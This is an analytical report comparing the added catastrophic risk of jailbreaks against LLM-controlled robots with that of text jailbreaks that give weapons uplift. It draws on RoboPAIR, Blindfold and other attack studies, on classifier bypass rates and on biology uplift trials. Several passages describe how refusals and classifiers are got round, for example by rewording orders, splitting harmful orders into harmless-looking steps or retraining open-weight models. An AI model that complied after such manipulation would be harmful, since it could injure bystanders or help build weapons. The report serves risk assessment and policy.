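# Robot Jailbreaks and Text Jailbreaks: Comparing How Much Harm Each Can Do

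## What is being compared, and how is harm measured?

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The term first became common for chatbots. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse requests for help with weapons or illegal drugs, but users and researchers keep finding wordings that get around the training. In the past few years, engineers have also begun to use LLMs to control robots, and these robots have the same weakness.

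A *text jailbreak* produces information that a person must then use, while a *robot jailbreak* produces a plan or command that a robot carries out. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. It refuses, but answers when he rewords the request. To hurt anyone, he must still obtain the materials, do the chemistry without poisoning himself, and find a way to release the nerve agent. Now suppose another man orders a robot dog to charge into people on a crowded railway platform. The model that plans the robot's movements refuses, but when he rewords the order, the robot sets off without him having to do anything more.

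Do robot jailbreaks add meaningful catastrophic risk to a world that already has text jailbreaks? In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) call the vulnerabilities of robots run by language models "significantly more serious" than those of chatbots, because robots can hurt people directly, through physical action. Someone whose main worry is an engineered pandemic would consider text jailbreaks more serious because of the scale of the possible harm. No published study appears to measure both kinds of jailbreak in one unit, so any comparison has to combine separate bodies of evidence, using terms agreed in advance.

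### From a sentence to a motor

In the design that Robey and colleagues describe, a language model acts as the planner. It breaks a spoken or typed instruction, such as "inspect the far corridor", into smaller steps, written as either a list of goals or a short computer program. The planner can call only the functions in the robot's application programming interface (API), the fixed list of commands that the robot accepts, such as "walk forward one metre", "sit down" or "take a picture". The controller, usually conventional software, converts each command into speeds and joint angles and then into electrical signals for the motors. The planner revises its plan using readings from the cameras and other sensors.

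This layering limits what a jailbreak can do. Robey and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot called the Clearpath Jackal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner but had no learned components in its mapping and control software. In such a set-up, the language model can't control the lower layers, so an attacker who has fooled it can order any action the API offers but no others. A collision-avoidance routine in the controller could in principle still stop the machine.

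A newer design, the *robot foundation model*, removes some of the layers. It is a large general-purpose model that turns instructions and camera images into robot actions, often without a separate planner that writes readable steps in between. Without that planner, engineers have fewer places to put a check.

Robey and colleagues also found that an attack built for chatbots transfers poorly to robots. They first tried PAIR, an automated method for testing whether chatbots can be talked out of their refusals. It tended to produce information, such as a tutorial, when they wanted executable commands. The commands it did produce were often impossible to carry out because they called functions the robot did not have or did not account for an obstacle in the way. The team's own method, RoboPAIR, therefore checks that the robot could actually run the output. A robot jailbreak succeeds only if the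 model complies and the resulting commands work on that robot in its surroundings. A text jailbreak needs only the model's compliance at first, and whether the instructions work is tested later, when somebody tries to follow them.

*Causal distance* is the number and difficulty of the steps between a model's output and an injury. It is short for the robot on the platform and long for the nerve agent.

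### Information and orders

The danger in a text jailbreak is what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using a fission reaction in a bomb. An *attention hazard* can arise even from facts that anyone could look up, because pointing an adversary to the potent methods of doing harm saves him from searching through a huge number of possible ones.

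A jailbroken chatbot can produce all three. Repeating public information can still help someone do harm if it picks out the right page among millions, so the attention hazard complicates critics' common objection that the model only repeated what was already on the internet.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard leaves out false information, so a chatbot that confidently gives a wrong recipe has not created one, though it may well endanger the person who tries it. Bostrom also excludes harm that words do as orders. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" spreads information that causes enormous harm, but Bostrom does not count it because the harm comes through the act of commanding. He was not writing about robots, but this exclusion fits them well because a jailbroken planner's output works as a command. The danger of that output depends on what carries it out, while the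 danger of a blueprint depends on who can read and use it.

Information risk therefore rises with the number of capable readers and how much of the information they lacked before, while command risk rises with the number, strength and speed of the machines that will carry out the commands.

### Measuring against what attackers already have

The comparison should count only the harm that each kind of jailbreak adds to what would have happened anyway. The *baseline* is what an attacker could already do without the AI system in question. *Uplift* is the increase in the attacker's ability over that baseline. *Marginal risk* is the expected harm that a technology adds beyond what existing means allow.

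The standard treatment of marginal risk comes from a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, for assessing how much these models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. Robots are not among the seven kinds of misuse it surveys, so the applications to jailbreaks below extend its method.

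1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, the way an attacker would carry it out, and the attacker's resources. "A jailbroken robot" is too vague. A lone man who steers one delivery robot into a queue and an intelligence service that seizes a manufacturer's whole product line are separate threats and need separate analyses.
2. **Existing risk.** How much of this harm occurs without the technology? For text, the comparison is with search engines, textbooks and trained chemists. For robots it is with cars, firearms and drones that a person flies by hand.
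3. **Existing defences.** Spam filters already catch many phishing emails, whoever or whatever wrote them. In the same way, controls on hazardous materials stand between a jailbroken answer and a weapon, and emergency stops, street barriers and police stand between a jailbroken robot and a crowd.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Only at this point does the analyst ask what the new technology changes. A model that recites biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that exists. A model that lets a novice produce sexual images of a particular person without her consent creates something that older software made much harder.
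5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Defenders adapt, sometimes with the same technology. A forecast that holds defences fixed will overstate the danger.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion rests on, including guesses about how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will take them up.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the studies might still be right, but that the studies alone did not demonstrate added risk. They then analyzed two cases themselves and found the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for non-consensual sexual imagery.

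Findings of this kind go out of date. The one on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it from one stage to the next. Astra is a closed model, so it does not refute a claim about open ones, but the 2024 baseline is now out of date. The baseline for robots will also change each time a cheaper drone or a more capable humanoid goes on sale.

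The method itself has lasted better. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) tell developers to compare each open release with existing tools and closed models before publishing it. A model that replicates what is already cheap and available elsewhere adds little risk. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Beijing-linked consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends lighter checks for releases well below the frontier and the heaviest checks, including outside audits, for releases that surpass the best closed models. They concede that most current evaluations still lack a systematic baseline. They also repeat a warning that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. An analyst who always compares today's robot with last year's could approve every new robot while the total risk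 grows large.

Asking whether robots add risk "when text jailbreaks already exist" can also mislead, because a text jailbreak belongs in the baseline for a robot attack only if the attacker could use it to reach the same result. Often he could not. Someone who wants to injure people on a train platform this afternoon gains little from instructions for making a chemical weapon, and his realistic alternative to a robot is a car or a knife. Two comparisons are therefore needed. The first is between robot jailbreaks and the ordinary means of physical violence, to find what the jailbreaks add. The second is between that addition and what text jailbreaks add to the existing means of making weapons, to find which deserves more worry.

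### The arithmetic of added harm

*Expected harm* is the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the loss per success. Added harm is the difference between two such products:

> **Added harm = (attempts × chance of success × loss per success, with the technology) − (attempts × chance of success × loss per success, without it)**

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this calculation to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each makes in a year. They estimated all the factors for nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, first assuming that attackers get negligible help from AI and then that they use it fully. They measured harm in every scenario as annual economic damage.

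In their models, an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so causal distance lowers the chance of success by adding steps that can fail. If an attack has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack works about 11 per cent of the time. If AI helps with only one step, the other nine are as hard as before.

The AI systems of the time raised the modelled total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the pattern of disagreement among their nine human experts supports this advice. In the one scenario these experts assessed, their estimates of quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. A comparison of jailbreaks has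 the same problem. Experiments usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted jailbreaks that meet the study's own definition of success. That rate helps estimate one part of the chance of success, but not how many people would try or what would happen to bystanders if they did.

Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have complete access to a system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Their estimates therefore describe what happens after a jailbreak has worked. The estimates also imply that jailbreaking a closed model adds less harm when an equally capable open-weight model is free to download.

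The *harm ceiling* is the largest loss that one attack of a given kind could plausibly cause. People often use it in place of expected harm when making an argument, but they should not. Two invented attacks show how much the two quantities can differ. For simplicity, the example assumes that every successful attack of a given kind kills the same number of people.

| | Weapon attack, without AI | Weapon attack, with AI | Machine attack, without AI | Machine attack, with AI |
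|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 12 |
| **Added by AI** | | **0.1** | | **2** |

The machine attack adds twenty times as many expected deaths as the weapon, even though the weapon's ceiling is 5,000 times higher and AI doubles its chance of success. Now suppose that AI instead raises the weapon's chance of success to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths from the weapon with AI become 10 a year, an addition of 9.9, which is about five times what the machine attack adds. The ceiling is the same in both cases, so the result changed only because of a small probability that nobody can observe directly. This is why the evidence on weapons uplift matters so much in this debate.

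The "without" column is also hard to fill in, because it has to include every means that attackers would otherwise use. If ten people who would each have driven a van into a crowd use robots instead, robot attacks rise by ten but the total number of attacks stays the same. If the robots do less harm than the vans would have, the added harm is negative.

People also care whether deaths happen together, not only how many are expected. In the table's fourth row, the weapon attack with AI averages 0.2 deaths a year, but it would kill 10,000 people at once, about once in 50,000 years. Governments and companies treat such an event as different in kind from the same number of deaths spread over millennia, and they have reason to, because it could overwhelm hospitals and disrupt public order. They therefore set a threshold above which a loss counts as catastrophic.

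### Where "catastrophic" begins

Legislators and companies have set very different thresholds for harm. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" in a footnote as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

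| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | OpenAI Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Thousands dead or gravely injured |
| Money | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Must be a single incident | Yes | Yes | No such condition in the definition |
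| Status | Enacted September 2025 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Version of April 2025, under revision |

These thresholds are policy choices and can change. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of the same bill describes a draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's final version became law in March 2026 and, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), moved closer to California's law and adopted some of its key definitions. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Its threshold may change too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI still applied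 it to Astra two weeks later.

Analysts who agree on the facts can disagree about whether robot jailbreaks are a catastrophic risk, depending on whether they use the state casualty thresholds or OpenAI's. A single lorry driven into a crowd has already killed more than fifty people, so a jailbroken self-driving lorry could plausibly cross California's or New York's threshold, both of which include serious injuries. No single robot now on sale could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands, so an attacker would need something like a *fleet compromise* to reach OpenAI's threshold. A fleet compromise is one attack that takes control of many robots sharing software or a model. The choice of threshold matters much less for text jailbreaks, because a successful biological weapon could cross either one.

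The single-incident condition has the opposite effect. A thousand separate robot attacks that each injured three people would not meet the state definitions, because injuries from separate incidents can't be added together. OpenAI's wording could allow a combined total.

Besides casualties, both state laws require that the incident involve a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or assault if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Robot jailbreaks fit these conditions less easily than weapons-related text jailbreaks, which match the first almost exactly. A robot jailbreak would have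 to meet the second or third, and a defendant could argue that the attacker giving the orders provides the human oversight. The small model inside many robots may also fall below the computing threshold.

Text harms can also fall outside both laws, which exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Legislators in effect wrote a baseline into the definition, much as Kapoor and colleagues would want, but this left out most of what Bostrom calls attention hazards. A chatbot that picked the one workable method out of a thousand public papers might give an attacker the help he most needed, and whether that counts would depend on how a court reads "substantially similar".

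## How much do text jailbreaks help someone build a mass-casualty weapon?

A text jailbreak helps someone build a mass-casualty weapon only if the model contains knowledge the attacker lacks, the jailbreak gets the model to reveal it, and the attacker achieves more with it than they could have with a search engine. People often treat evidence for one of these conditions as proof of all three.

Most of the research is about biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for that focus. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and DNA synthesis, reagent kits and standard laboratory equipment have become cheaper or easier to get. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the danger as unlikely but high-impact, and says its own staff disagree about how large it is.

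### What the models know

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions cover problems that come up in virology laboratories, and the person or model must pick every correct statement from a list. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Claude models' scores rose from below the expert level to well above it within a year.

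Running a project takes much more than answering one question, and newer tests cover more of that work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology with software and lets them use tools over many steps. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a separate laboratory test, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which measures and mixes small volumes. The robot joined pieces of DNA.

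Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, they argue that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They dispute the belief that the need for *tacit knowledge* prevents amateurs from building one. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and they argue that a language model can put those things into words. They then questioned Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about recovering live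 poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate.

The bomb-maker's case is good evidence that an amateur can overcome a lack of training. It is much weaker evidence of how often amateurs fail, because nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. He also worked with chemicals, which don't have to be kept alive as pathogens do. The poliovirus dialogues tested whether the text was correct, but the dispute is mostly about what a reader could do with it.

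A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the poliovirus finding but also cites controlled studies that found limited evidence of substantial help beyond what the internet already offers. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work at a top-security American laboratory, says a major problem for experienced people is turning a virus into a weapon, not necessarily making the virus. If he is right, an attacker could still fail even with help from a model that passes every virology test.

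### Getting past the safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other safeguards to refusal training. It can use *classifiers*, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block exchanges that look dangerous. It can also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and close them. Anthropic's classifiers work in real time and target a narrow class of harmful information. When Anthropic introduced the method in early 2025, it reported that classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts on a test model from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

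An attacker with a 4.4 per cent success rate can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance, he would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts. In practice, his attempts would resemble one another, so their chances would not be independent, and the company might close his account before the sixteenth.

A single successful jailbreak would not help him much either. In the largest laboratory trial, described below, novices with access to AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day over as many as 39 sessions, or up to about 900 prompts each. To get that much help, he would need a jailbreak that kept working for weeks. Only some of the questions in a weapons project would look dangerous, but the classifiers could catch him on any of those.

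The safeguards on commercial models in 2025 seem to have stopped few people from getting help with the underlying science. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to several of these models and found that 89.6 per cent showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. The figure comes largely from participants' written comments, which the team analysed with the help of language models, so it doesn't separate people who never met a refusal from those who talked the model out of one. The tasks were test questions relevant to biosecurity, and the models would probably have refused open requests for a weapon more often.

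Reports from ordinary use are harder to assess. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, reports that users can bypass the refusals of ChatGPT and other chatbots. It adds that OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not notify the authorities. An AI system generated the summary, so its claim that the instructions are accurate is weak evidence.

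Tighter safeguards also block more legitimate scientists. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals do, since a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But these answers would also mislead any honest researcher whom the system wrongly flagged as an attacker.

Classifiers and account monitoring cannot protect an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. Reflection AI's first open-weight model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These figures are averages across many kinds of harm, and they describe Beam as released, before any retraining by users.

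A developer can instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge a model never learned, although a user might supply the missing documents.

Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the International AI Safety Report, which WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites. If that gap has held, and if it applies to biology, anyone can now download a model at least as capable as the mid-2025 closed models that researchers used in most of the trials below. Jailbreaking a closed model today adds the difference in capability between the newest closed models and the best open ones, which is much smaller than the difference between a chatbot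 and a search engine.

### Better answers and better plans

Zhang and colleagues measured how much language models help novices with biology tasks on paper. They recruited 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, and gave them eight groups of tasks. Novices got about 5 per cent right with the internet alone and over 17 per cent with several models to consult. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5.

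On the virology test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with the models and 5.1 per cent without them. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2 per cent, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, and novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. Many participants evidently did not know how to use the models well, or did not recognise a good answer when they got one.

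The models gave no measurable help on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2 per cent without them and 53.4 per cent with them. The researchers gave participants the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect that the task therefore tested reading rather than searching. If so, much of a model's help is in finding the right document, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

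Anthropic's planning trial in 2025 came closer to what an attacker would do. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through two outside firms, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports that people who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

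A similarly designed experiment in 2023 found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. Anthropic attributes the change to better models. Safeguards may also explain some of the change, because participants in the 2023 experiment used public models that sometimes refused to help.

Each group was so small that one or two unusually able participants could have changed the result. A higher grade also does not necessarily mean a workable plan. In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates as part of its assessment of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI help scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

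### Results in the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may hold novices back less than many have suggested, which fits Brent and McKelvey's argument. But it also counts against the claim that AI gives novices the ability they lack, because a model has less to add if amateurs can manage with the internet alone.

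Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what happens after the safeguards have failed.

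The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Hong and colleagues told them the goal of each task but not the method, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

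The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

This result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. On average, the forecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to succeed. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

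They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI making people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than doubling their chances.

The detailed results suggest that AI helped, but unevenly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, a task in which the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any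 single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

An uplift of 1.42 on one task can't be used directly in the calculation of expected harm, because an attack needs many tasks and small gains multiply. If an attack had five difficult steps and AI made each of them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be almost six times as likely to succeed. At 2.62, the top of the interval, it would be more than 120 times as likely. In the invented example in the previous section, a hundredfold increase was enough to make the weapon a greater danger than the machine attack. This calculation assumes the same gain at every step, which is a high estimate of AI's help, and the people in the trial who attempted three core tasks showed no overall gain. Even so, the range of results shows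 that the interval is too wide to settle much.

### Why plans improved more than laboratory work

The planning and laboratory trials tested different parts of the job. A plan for acquiring a weapon includes finding materials and setting up somewhere to work. Hong and colleagues gave both groups a working laboratory and supplies, so AI help with those parts could raise a plan's grade without changing the results of the laboratory trial.

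Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a test. A grader can give a plan credit for its good parts even if one part is wrong, but an experiment with the wrong DNA sequence fails even if the rest of the advice is good. An expert might spot the error, but a novice may not know enough to doubt the answer or ask the right follow-up question. Hong and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the gap between the models' test scores and the participants' results.

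YouTube was probably popular because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants in the AI group could also have shown the models photographs of a failing experiment, but 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image. More practice with AI might help, although the participants who used it most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

The two sets of results may not conflict. The laboratory trial is compatible with a moderate benefit in the laboratory, which could easily accompany a large benefit on paper. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse hazardous biology requests, interprets the trial similarly, as evidence of a gap between knowledge and laboratory skill but also of some uplift.

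The laboratory trial should carry more weight in estimating the harm from a jailbreak, since an attacker needs a working weapon rather than a high score. A METR researcher helped run the trial, and METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. METR also warns that trials like this may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, where users have more time to learn and other companies build tools that make a model more useful.

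### What has changed since mid-2025

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people over a year. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about what novices can physically do with AI is more than a year old.

A repeat would probably find a larger effect. The models made specific errors in DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer of them. People have also had another year to get used to using AI. The liquid-handling robot in *ABC-Bench* suggests that someone with access to such a machine might need less manual skill. Other obstacles may have changed less. A better model still can't do the pipetting itself, and a novice who can't tell healthy cells from dying ones may not think to ask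 about them.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. An experienced biologist starts much closer to success and can catch a model's mistakes, so a modest gain for an expert could matter more than a large gain for a beginner. METR says that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

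For now, developers have to classify their models without this evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's judgements have become more worrying over time, at least for its strongest models.

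| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training; added stronger safeguards as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Probably past CB-1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1; judged below CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, with some uncertainty |
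| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as CB-1, but not CB-2 |

Anthropic also said that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The novice trials addressed a different worry. A jailbreak of such a model could matter most to people who already have money, equipment and training. The rating for Opus 5 came only a month after Anthropic had described the uplift from the smaller Sonnet 5 as limited, so the danger of a jailbreak depends heavily on the model.

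OpenAI uses a different scale. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, OpenAI executives expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" level for biological risk. The company was worried about "novice uplift", meaning help that would let people with limited scientific knowledge create biological weapons. A month later, OpenAI applied the "high" level to ChatGPT Agent, again as a precaution.

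These ratings reflect caution more than measured uplift. Companies used to reassure themselves by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Now that the models do better, the tests can no longer rule out the danger, so a cautious company raises the rating even if nobody has shown that a novice could build a weapon. METR would like to see new laboratory trials about every six months. A trial showing that AI raised completion rates by 15 percentage points would be far stronger evidence of uplift than any rating a developer has published so far.

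## What have robot jailbreak experiments physically shown?

Researchers have jailbroken real robots into moving when they should have refused. In one experiment, a robot arm clipped the hair of a toy that stood in for a person. But most published success rates measure a weaker result, such as a written plan, a one-word answer or a movement in a simulator. Research on biological weapons has a similar gap between test scores and laboratory results.

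### How far each experiment went

A jailbreak usually works on a robot's planner, and an experiment can stop there or follow the commands through the controller to the motors.

The possible results, from weakest to strongest, are a harmful written plan or answer, simulated motion, motion of a real robot, contact with an object or dummy, and injury to a person.

Robey and colleagues tested three systems with RoboPAIR. Around the same time, *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported jailbreaking a real robot arm through spoken conversation. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Blindfold, an attack that replaces a harmful order with a series of harmless-looking steps. In *JailWAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control a robot's movements directly. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026)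 introduced a standard test for comparing attacks.

| Experiment | What ran | Strongest result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, driving model | A language model shown recorded video | Written plan | A plan that would be dangerous if a vehicle followed it |
| Yeke and colleagues | A robotics model shown still images | Written answer | The model answers "okay" to a harmful request |
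| Liu and colleagues | Eight robot models in two simulators | Simulated motion | Any departure from safe motion, including getting stuck |
| Huang and colleagues, simulators | Language-model planners in four simulators | Simulated motion | Two measures: the order passes the safeguards, and the robot then completes the task |
| Robey and colleagues, Jackal | A small wheeled robot | Real motion | The robot takes actions that bring about the requested one |
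| Zhang and colleagues | A robot arm, besides simulators | Real motion | The model issues an unsafe action |
| Robey and colleagues, Go2 | A commercial robot dog | Contact with obstacles | The robot physically performs the requested action |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | A six-jointed robot arm | Contact with a toy | The same two measures as in the simulators |

No team used injury as its measure of success, and definitions of success differ so much that a higher success rate in one study doesn't mean its attack is more dangerous. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) review 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large AI models. They deal with this problem by rating each attack's effectiveness only under the conditions of its original paper.

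Some attacks on robots don't have to overcome a refusal. An attacker might plant hidden behaviour in a model before anyone installs it, or tamper with the software that connects the robot's parts. Gong and colleagues cite examples of both. A robot hijacked in one of these ways could do as much damage as a jailbroken one. Testing it would show what the machine can physically do, but not how easily someone could jailbreak the model into doing it.

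### Thirty-five out of thirty-five

The best-known robot jailbreak results come from RoboPAIR in 2024. Robey and colleagues tried seven harmful tasks five times each on three systems, for 35 attempts per system. They compared RoboPAIR with several other ways of asking, including a direct request and a follow-up that repeated the order with fewer details about its purpose.

| System | Plain request | Simple follow-up | RoboPAIR |
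|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins driving model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal wheeled robot | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 robot dog | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

An attack that succeeded in all 35 attempts could still fail sometimes. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 92 per cent of the time would succeed 35 times in a row in about one in twenty such experiments. Five repetitions of the same task are probably not independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

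The three perfect scores also represent very different events. NVIDIA's Dolphins, a language model trained to interpret driving scenes, did not control a vehicle in this experiment. The researchers showed it seven short clips from a public collection of driving videos and asked for plans to hit a bus, run into pedestrians or drive off a bridge, among other things. They counted an attempt as successful when the model wrote a plan that would be dangerous if a vehicle followed it.

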